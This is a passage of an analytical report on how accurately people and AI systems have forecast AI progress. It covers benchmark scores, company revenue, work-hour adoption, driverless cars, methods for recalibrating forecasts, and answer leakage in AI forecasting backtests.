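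| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result | Expected change as a share of actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
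| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | about 900% |

Epoch AI judged the median forecasts to be close on every benchmark except Cybench, where the median was too low. The revised OSWorld result makes the OSWorld median look clearly too low as well. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, which is a hacking test.

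The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterward. Combining the two groups gave an aggregate within one percentage point of the result.

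The survey also covered the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, 65% for the same change in model autonomy, and 30% for a change from medium to high on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The organizers voided a fourth question, on persuasion. The three forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But calibrated forecasts with these probabilities would average 0.23, so the result is little evidence of poor calibration with only three outcomes.

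On the third rating, many forecasters doubted that AI could help experts devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's definition also covered meaningful help to people with only basic training, and AI provided that sooner than forecasters expected.

The respondents were an unusual group, mostly followers of AI Digest who expected rapid progress. Of the 73% who reported professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to outdo people at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Their revenue forecast was barely half the actual figure, though such a group might have been expected to overestimate AI's commercial success. They overestimated public concern, perhaps because many of them were very worried themselves.

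### Why the revenue forecasts were too low

Some respondents may have thought the question was about total revenue in 2025 instead of annualized revenue, which is the latest revenue extrapolated to a full year. Epoch AI read the 33 written explanations and found only two that clearly referred to total 2025 revenue. Nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, and the rest were ambiguous.

An outdated starting figure probably contributed more to the error. The \$4.7 billion on the survey form was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the total at the end of that year was closer to \$6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold from the figure on the form. The same growth from \$6.4 billion would have given about \$22 billion and removed roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, because revenue rose 4.8-fold in 2025 and many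 respondents had expected it to double or triple.

Some forecasters did allow for such fast growth. Seven people also answered this question on Metaculus (*What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported*, 2024). Their median was \$15.7 billion, but they gave a 25% chance to more than \$29.8 billion and a 15% chance to more than \$40 billion. The result of \$30.4 billion was just above their 75th percentile, which should happen about a quarter of the time. The AI Digest respondents gave narrower ranges. Of the 111 who gave a valid 80% interval for revenue, only 58% included the actual figure.

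Forecasts were too low again in 2026. Todd reports that LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach \$90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of the year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the total at \$105 billion in August, up from \$30 billion at the start of the year. Even the fast AI 2027 scenario had the leading company at \$38 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about \$65 billion.

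The companies were surprised too. According to Epoch AI, investor reports suggested that Anthropic expected its revenue to grow fourfold or less in 2026, but it grew about sevenfold in seven months. Companies have reasons to budget cautiously, but Anthropic's low estimate makes it harder to attribute the outside forecasters' errors to a lack of knowledge about the business.

Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026 was much higher, at \$225 billion, and could still prove too high. You and Bye estimate that revenue took about four months to double after March. At that pace, the August total would grow to about \$210 billion in December.

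The exact total depends on how each company accounts for sales of model access through cloud providers. Anthropic counts the full price customers pay as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. This makes Anthropic's figures look larger by comparison, and it means that forecasters asked about the two companies' combined revenue are predicting a sum of figures that measure different things.

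### Work hours

LEAP's experts also forecast the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI. Murphy and colleagues report median forecasts of 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. Todd reports that the result for 2025 was 5.7%. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives a figure of 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026.

The experts again underestimated the share for 2025, even though they overestimated its growth, because the survey form gave them a starting figure that was too low. The form put the 2024 share at 2%, based on an early version of a study whose authors later revised their estimates to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts expected the share to double from 2%, but it grew by about 39% from the revised midpoint.

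These two errors may largely cancel out in the later forecasts. The share rose by 2.2 percentage points in about a year and a half. If it keeps gaining points at that rate, it will reach about 8.5% at the end of 2027 and 13% at the end of 2030. If it instead keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach about 10% and 23% in those years. The experts' forecast of 8% for 2027 looks slightly low, and their 18% for 2030 is near the midpoint between the two projections.

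For 2025, the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 2.5% and 6%, so the result fell inside the 50% range. This is weak evidence that the experts were well calibrated, though the match was accidental because the baseline was incorrect.

Measurement is a serious problem here. The revised estimate for 2024 ranges from 1.6% to 6.6%, a gap wider than all the growth since then. Surveys of businesses and workers also differ widely on adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers said in November that they used generative AI for work.

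One LEAP panelist pointed out a problem that even perfect data would not solve. If AI cuts the time needed for a legal brief from five hours to half an hour, it is unclear whether the survey should count half an hour of AI-assisted work or five hours. If it counts half an hour, the measured share could stop rising, or even fall, while AI takes over more of the work.

### Economic growth and jobs

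Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on the wider economy in the near term, and so far they appear to be right. Todd, who had expected the same, writes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61%, and even the moderate scenario included AI that completes five-day coding tasks. Yet the median economist forecast GDP growth of about 2.5% a year, close to the historical trend.

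The economists expected organizations to take years to adopt AI, as they had with electricity and personal computers, and they expected shortages of energy and chips to slow growth further. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress.

Forecasts that AI will have little effect are easy to get right over a year or two. The FRED Blog reports that workers' estimates of the share of work hours AI saves them rose from 1.6% to 2.2% between late 2024 and mid-2026. If workers had turned all the extra time into output, annual productivity growth would have been only about 0.4 percentage points higher, a difference that ordinary variation could easily hide. The early results therefore cannot show whether "no effect" or "a modest effect" was the better forecast.

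The forecasts for later years will be a better test. LEAP's median expert expects white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if earlier growth continued. The median forecasts for total US employment in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* are changes of +1% by 2027, −0.5% by 2030 and −4% by 2035.

### Self-driving vehicles

Crowd forecasts of driverless cars have a more mixed record than executives' early promises, which partly explain the cars' reputation for always being a few years away. Crowds were sometimes too cautious about when the technology would first appear, and they seem more prone to overestimating how quickly it will spread.

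zavaindar (2015), in *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?*, put the question to Metaculus users about two years ahead. The 198 forecasters gave a 35% chance, and the question resolved "no". That is a respectable Brier score of 0.12.

Metaculus forecasters expected a less ambitious milestone, the sale of Level 3 self-driving cars, later than it happened. These cars let drivers take their eyes off the road in some situations, such as on a highway in clear weather. In *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed*, the median forecast for when they would go on sale was October 2022, and the 25th percentile was August 2021. The question resolved to April 2021.

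Early technical steps also came quickly on the questions in Wharton's *2016 Vehicle Innovations Forecasting Challenge*, a tournament with 1,530 forecasters. Three of its four questions on autonomous vehicles resolved in favor of rapid progress. The fourth asked whether Google would announce public testing of its fully autonomous cars before 2017. It resolved "no", but the announcement came less than four months after the deadline.

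Forecasts of wide use look more doubtful. In Metaculus' *In what year will half of new cars sold in the US*, the median date for half of new US cars to be fully autonomous is December 2031. Goldman Sachs lowered its forecast for Level 4 cars, which need no human help but work only in limited conditions, from 3.5% to 2.5% of global sales in 2030. The US may move faster than the world as a whole, but if its share in 2030 is near 2.5%, that share would have to grow about twentyfold in little more than a year to match the Metaculus median.

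A more modest milestone in LEAP is the share of US ride-hailing trips taken in vehicles with Level 4 or higher driving automation. Murphy and colleagues estimated it at 0.27% in late 2024.

| Group | Median forecast for 2027 | Median forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% |
| Public | 5% | 12% |

The experts' forecast for 2027 requires the share to nearly triple every year. One panelist extrapolated the growth of Waymo's robotaxi fleet and got 1.4% of rides at the start of 2028 and 18% at the start of 2031, then adjusted the forecast upward because Tesla might add many more cars. If the unadjusted extrapolation is right, the superforecasters will be close for 2027 but much too low for 2030, while the experts will be far too high for 2027 and nearly right for 2030.

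### Do the errors share a direction?

Five of these forecasts have a clear direction of error. AI advanced faster than the median forecast on revenue in 2025, revenue in 2026, work hours in 2025 and the date of Level 3 cars, and more slowly on public concern. If each error were equally likely to go either way, there would be a 3 in 8 chance that at least four of the five shared a direction. The evidence for a consistent bias is weaker still because the two revenue errors both reflect the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic.

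Forecast errors may depend more on the type of deployment than on any general tendency to expect too little. Revenue can rise quickly when a limited number of customers start paying much more, and You and Bye suggest that AI coding agents caused such a jump after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. But the share of all work hours or all car sales rises only when a large part of the population changes its habits. In 2025, the three companies' revenue grew 4.8-fold while the share of work hours with AI assistance grew by less than half, so using one measure to forecast the other would have produced a large error.

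The AI Digest respondents' 80% intervals provide the most direct check on calibration. On the five capability benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the result, very close to the expected 80%. On the deployment questions, revenue and public concern, only 65% did. This suggests the forecasters were more overconfident about deployment than about capability. But the 222 deployment intervals were scored against just two outcomes, and a year of more ordinary revenue growth could have reversed the comparison.

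## Whether new forecasts should be corrected for past errors

LEAP's experts underestimated benchmark scores and work hours, so a reader might want to move their median date for AGI, 2050, somewhat earlier. Weather services routinely make such corrections, and one removed most of the European ensemble's miscalibration at Niamey. But weather services can learn the correction from a long series of rainy and dry days. The record for AI covers only a few years, and many of the forecast errors in it probably have a common cause.

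### How recalibration works

Recalibration replaces a stated probability with the frequency at which events with similar forecasts have happened. When there are few outcomes, people usually fit a smooth curve such as

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

$p$ is the stated probability and $p^*$ is the corrected one. The slope $\beta$ has the same effect as the exponent in extremizing, and a positive $\alpha$ raises every forecast.

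Suppose events given a 20% chance have happened 40% of the time, and $\beta$ is 1. The correction multiplies the odds by 2.67, so a new forecast of 5% becomes 12% and one of 50% becomes 73%. The record covers only forecasts of 20%, so both corrections depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI forecasting system that uses statistical calibration to counteract the biases of language models. Such a system can answer hundreds of short-range questions in a few months, which gives its developers plenty of outcomes to fit the correction to.

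For dates, scaling the expected wait works better than shifting the whole distribution by the average past error, though shifting is the simplest method. If milestones arrived two years before a group's medians on average, shifting subtracts two years from its new dates, which puts a milestone expected in 18 months in the past. With scaling, if past milestones took two-thirds as long as the group expected, 18 months becomes 12 and 15 years becomes 10. The average also has to include milestones that haven't arrived yet, or the early arrivals will exaggerate the error.

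Correcting a new forecast for past errors assumes that the errors will persist and that the forecasters haven't already adjusted for them. If a panel noticed that its past forecasts had been five years too late and moved its median from 2045 to 2040, subtracting another five years would correct the same error twice.

The direction of the correction depends on whose forecast it is. Todd found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and that developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Lifland's 2025 simulation also seems to have given too early a date. Lifland and colleagues report that he now considers his own median of 2030 more accurate than the simulation's December 2028. Moving every AI forecast earlier would have made both the leaders' forecasts and the simulation's less accurate.

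The right correction also depends on the subject of the forecast. One participant in the AI Digest survey for 2025 wrote in the blog Planned Obsolescence that their forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. Correcting both in the same direction would have made one of them worse.

### Why the errors might persist

In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, described two explanations for the repeated underestimates. One is that good forecasters' usual method fails for AI. They start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly for what is different now. On most subjects this works better than reasoning from big ideas, but for AI the big idea may be right. His example is scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers use more computing power and data.

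A base rate can produce the same percentage error every year. Suppose a quantity doubles annually, from 1 to 32 over five years. A forecaster who adds the average yearly increase over the latest five years, 6.2, predicts about 38 for the next year, but the result is 64. A year later the same method gives 76, and the result is 128. Both forecasts are 40% too low, so multiplying the next one by 1.7 would correct it if the doubling continued. If growth stopped at 128, the corrected forecast would be twice the result.

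The evidence from real forecasts is mixed on whether a correction would have helped. In 2025, the growth factor for AI revenue was 1.4 times what the median AI Digest respondent had expected. LEAP's superforecasters later expected revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic to reach \$90 billion by the end of 2026. Multiplying that forecast by 1.4 raises it to about \$127 billion, which will be closer to the truth if the year-end total exceeds about \$109 billion. The total had already reached \$105 billion in August. But this would be only one success, and the correction is based on a different group's error.

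A correction fitted to all the questions in Open Philanthropy's Metaculus tournament would not have changed later benchmark forecasts, but one fitted only to the tournament's benchmark questions would have raised them. Raising them would have improved LEAP's forecast for FrontierMath. But any sizable increase would have made all three AI Digest benchmark medians worse, because those for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right and the one for SWE-bench Verified was already too high.

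### One shock or a lasting bias

Alexander's other explanation is that the underestimates from 2022 to 2026 were one large correlated failure. Some experts therefore expect a reversion to the mean. If they are right, a correction fitted to those years would make forecasts place milestones too early just as progress slowed.

Suppose ten outcomes each fall 1.28 standard deviations above the center of the forecast, which is the 90th percentile of a normal distribution. If the errors are independent, their mean has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, and lies 4 standard errors from zero. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the standard error is

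$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 9\times 0.8}{10}} \approx 0.91$$

and the mean lies only 1.4 standard errors from zero. By the formula for the effective number of questions, the ten outcomes are then worth 1.2 independent ones.

To decide how much to correct, a reader also needs a view of how large lasting biases usually are. Suppose the reader starts out thinking that a bias is equally likely in either direction, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same scale. If the average error is $\bar{e}$ and its standard error is $s$, the best estimate of the lasting bias is

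$$\bar{e}\times\frac{0.25}{0.25+s^2}$$

The table applies this to several records in which every outcome falls 1.28 standard deviations above the center.

| Record | Distance of mean from zero, in standard errors | Chance of a mean this high if forecasts are calibrated | Best correction, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 independent outcomes | 4.0 | 1 in 40,000 | 0.91 |
| 10 outcomes, correlation 0.8 | 1.4 | 1 in 13 | 0.30 |
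| 100 outcomes, correlation 0.8 | 1.4 | 1 in 13 | 0.30 |
| Two separate periods with 5 outcomes each, correlation 0.8 within a period | 2.0 | 1 in 41 | 0.48 |

For a date forecast with a standard deviation of 4 years, the correction would be 3.7 years if the errors were independent and 1.2 years if they had a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, adding ninety questions about the same period would barely change the correction. Splitting the original ten outcomes across two periods would help much more.

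The record on benchmarks probably counts as between one period and two. Forecasters were too slow in the tournament that began in 2019, in the 2022 tournament and in LEAP's first surveys, but the growth of large language models contributed to all three errors. Under the table's assumptions, that would justify correcting for between a quarter and two-fifths of the average past error. The exact share depends on the assumed 0.5 and 0.8, which nobody can estimate well. Correcting for the full past error would be reasonable only for someone nearly sure that the bias was permanent.

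Part of a past error also disappears without any correction. When AI advances faster than forecast, new forecasts start from the higher level it has reached. For example, anyone who forecasts FrontierMath scores today knows that the best score is above 90%. Only errors about the pace of future progress need correcting.

### Have forecasters already adjusted?

LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 is the best place to check whether forecasters have changed their views. Its AGI question was new, so the answers can't be compared with earlier ones. But the Forecasting Research Institute repeated one question from the first survey, held in the summer of 2025, about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. Forecasters answered on a ten-level scale by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

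| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters had predicted slower progress than the experts on most AI questions, and they changed their forecasts the most, closing about half the gap. But 74% of the participants who answered both times stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The question also concerns the size of AI's impact, so an expert could raise their answer without expecting any milestone sooner.

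The adjustment seems to have been incomplete, because the median expert in the same survey still expected task length to grow much more slowly than it had recently. Correcting the task-length forecast toward faster progress would therefore probably improve it. It is much less clear that such a correction would improve the forecast AGI date, which also depends on when the panelists will agree that AGI exists.

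Some individual forecasters have adjusted more fully than the panel. Todd writes that by the end of 2025 he had stopped expecting a return to the slower trend from before 2024, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterward. He predicted an 80% time horizon of 6 hours for the end of 2026, almost double the panel's median. Kokotajlo and colleagues also shortened their timelines in April 2026. Applying the panel's correction to these individuals' forecasts would probably overshoot, and Todd's revenue forecast of \$225 billion may be too high even without it.

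The next AI Digest survey will provide another test. According to the AI Futures Project, it closed on January 25, 2026, and covers benchmark scores, revenue, AI's speedup of work and public opinion. Its respondents could see the 2025 results, so the outcomes at the end of 2026 will help show whether they overcorrected on revenue.

### AI forecasters as a remedy

If human forecasters keep making the same error, AI systems might do better. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench is the institute's test of AI forecasting on questions that are still open. Half of the questions come from prediction platforms, and the other half are generated automatically from data series such as stock prices and economic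 statistics.

The top system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would occur 41% of the time. For entries by xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest difference in either direction. The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters last answered in 2024 and the AI systems are now forecasting different questions. The institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

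Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Live tournaments offer some support for parity. The Hindustan Times reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September. Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head tests.

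Forecasters also underestimated AI progress on this milestone. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI probably reached parity with the baseline five months later. Parity is not quite a win, though, and some superforecasters had warned that with so many AI entries, one would eventually get a winning score by chance.

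Language models' parity with human forecasters on general questions is weak evidence of how well they forecast AI milestones. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that their forecasting ability varies greatly with the subject and wording of the question. Many ForecastBench questions also reward careful use of base rates, a method that may be failing on AI. Alexander writes that the top AI forecasters, like the top human ones, have underestimated AI progress, including on the Millennium problems.

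In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, for example, Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, explaining that the goal would be extremely hard to reach "without transformative AI acceleration". But LEAP's experts give a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least as large as agriculture's. If the chance of halving colds were 30% in that case and 7% otherwise, the overall forecast should be about 15%.

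Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a forecaster given this prompt raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what fast progress would imply. This amounts to a crude recalibration. Asking for conditional forecasts, such as the effect of a policy if superintelligence arrives by 2030, may eventually work better. But about a year earlier, when the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

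AI systems can also make the opposite mistake and follow a trend too far. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested language models on 50 simulated epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed them. The models were given the rising phase as unlabeled numbers and asked for forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. More capable models gave worse forecasts because they raised the top of their forecast range to follow the growth and were further off when it ended. When growth was linear before a similar drop, more capable models did better.

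Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation. In a Brazilian case, the output of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 included the possibility that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high. In the simulated strategy games they also used, Brier scores on yes-or-no questions did not reveal the problem. More capable models had better Brier scores but worse continuous ranked probability scores at long range.

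AI revenue and time horizons grow exponentially, and either could slow abruptly. An upward correction could therefore help an AI forecaster that relies on base rates but harm one that extrapolates. A developer would have to score the system's whole forecast distributions on AI questions to find out which kind they had.

### Leaked answers in backtests

Collecting those scores for questions about the future takes years, so developers use backtests, in which a system forecasts past events as if they had not happened yet. The outcomes can leak in through the web pages the system reads or the text it was trained on.

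Date filters on search engines don't reliably keep out pages that reveal the answer to a forecasting question. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for pages on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, using Google's filter to exclude anything published after each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. Some pages had changed since their publication date. Others were old articles with new headlines beside them, such as a 2016 article on North Korean missiles that displayed a link about a launch in December 2023.

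The researchers then had a language model forecast 93 questions for which they had found a page with the answer. Its Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages, which is barely better than chance. The score was about 0.11 when the pages contained strong hints or the answer, which would make the model look like a very good forecaster.

Developers can add further safeguards. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses date filters, a language model that checks for leaks, limits on the dates its other tools can access, and a block on the sites used to resolve the questions. But some clues are hard to remove. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a filter for pages from before 2020 and got an article on the Electoral College, which was relevant only because of the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

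Leaks from training data are harder still to detect. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as a pull on the forecast toward the true outcome. If the pull covers a fraction $w$ of the distance, the squared error falls by a fraction

$$1-(1-w)^2 = w(2-w)$$

so half of the full pull already removes 75% of the error. Suppose an honest forecast gave 5% to an event that happened. A half-strength leak would raise it to 52.5% and cut the Brier score from 0.90 to 0.23. If the honest forecast was 95%, the score could improve by at most 0.0025.

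A leak therefore helps most on questions whose outcomes surprised people. This is a serious problem for AI questions, because a developer would use the surprises of 2024 to 2026 to test whether a system still underestimates AI. A model that had been exposed to news of the Navier–Stokes solution could seem to have overcome this bias when it was only reproducing the reported outcome.

The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on events from before its training data ends than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check is unreliable. They took only questions that resolved after each model's training data ended, so no outcome could have leaked, and split them into an earlier and a later half. Four of five leading models still did significantly better on the earlier half. Training data is legitimately more informative about events soon after it ends than about later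 ones. A better check is to compare the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the outcomes. With their improved tests, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in the five models at the dates they checked. Backtests can therefore be useful, but forecasts on unresolved questions are safer evidence.

### Trend baselines, weights and separate forecasts

Extrapolating the recent trend is a simpler way to avoid the base-rate error, because it starts from the current level and needs no estimate of past bias. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecasts failed to beat this kind of extrapolation. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) used a trend to project that AI models would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. A team of ten bots tied with ten professionals in the summer, so even this date may be too late, although the projection was for single models with a standard prompt.

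Trends can break, as the one in pretraining loss did, and the result of extrapolating them depends on the starting point, so a trend is most useful as a published baseline. Experts whose forecasts fall far below it, as LEAP's did on task length, should be able to say why they expect a slowdown.

Another option is to give more weight to forecasters with good records. On the AI Digest questions for 2025, three members of the AI Futures Project who shared their results ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did well on cybersecurity and public concern, but predicted too much progress on some other benchmarks. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, so the 2025 results give no reason to favor either group's long-range dates. With so few independent outcomes, heavy weights would mostly reward forecasters who happened to guess the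 shared surprise correctly.

In its August update, the AI Futures Project took a third approach and published the components of its forecast separately. Readers can see the results of the time-horizon, revenue and coding-uplift methods, as well as each author's own forecast and the reasons for any adjustment. For example, Kokotajlo set his forecast for the automated coder one month earlier than the model's to reflect how AI progress had compared with the AI 2027 scenario. He noted that progress at 60% of the scenario's pace, rather than 75%, would point to early 2028.

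The update also states that the forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, which the group had not made clear before. If regulation delays the automated coder, that delay won't count as an error in the new forecasts, so their record won't be directly comparable with that of the old ones.

A forecaster who applies a correction should publish both the original and corrected figures. Suppose a panel's median for a milestone is 2034 and the corrected date is 2032. If only 2032 is published, later readers can't tell whether an error came from the panel or the correction, and they may correct the forecast again.
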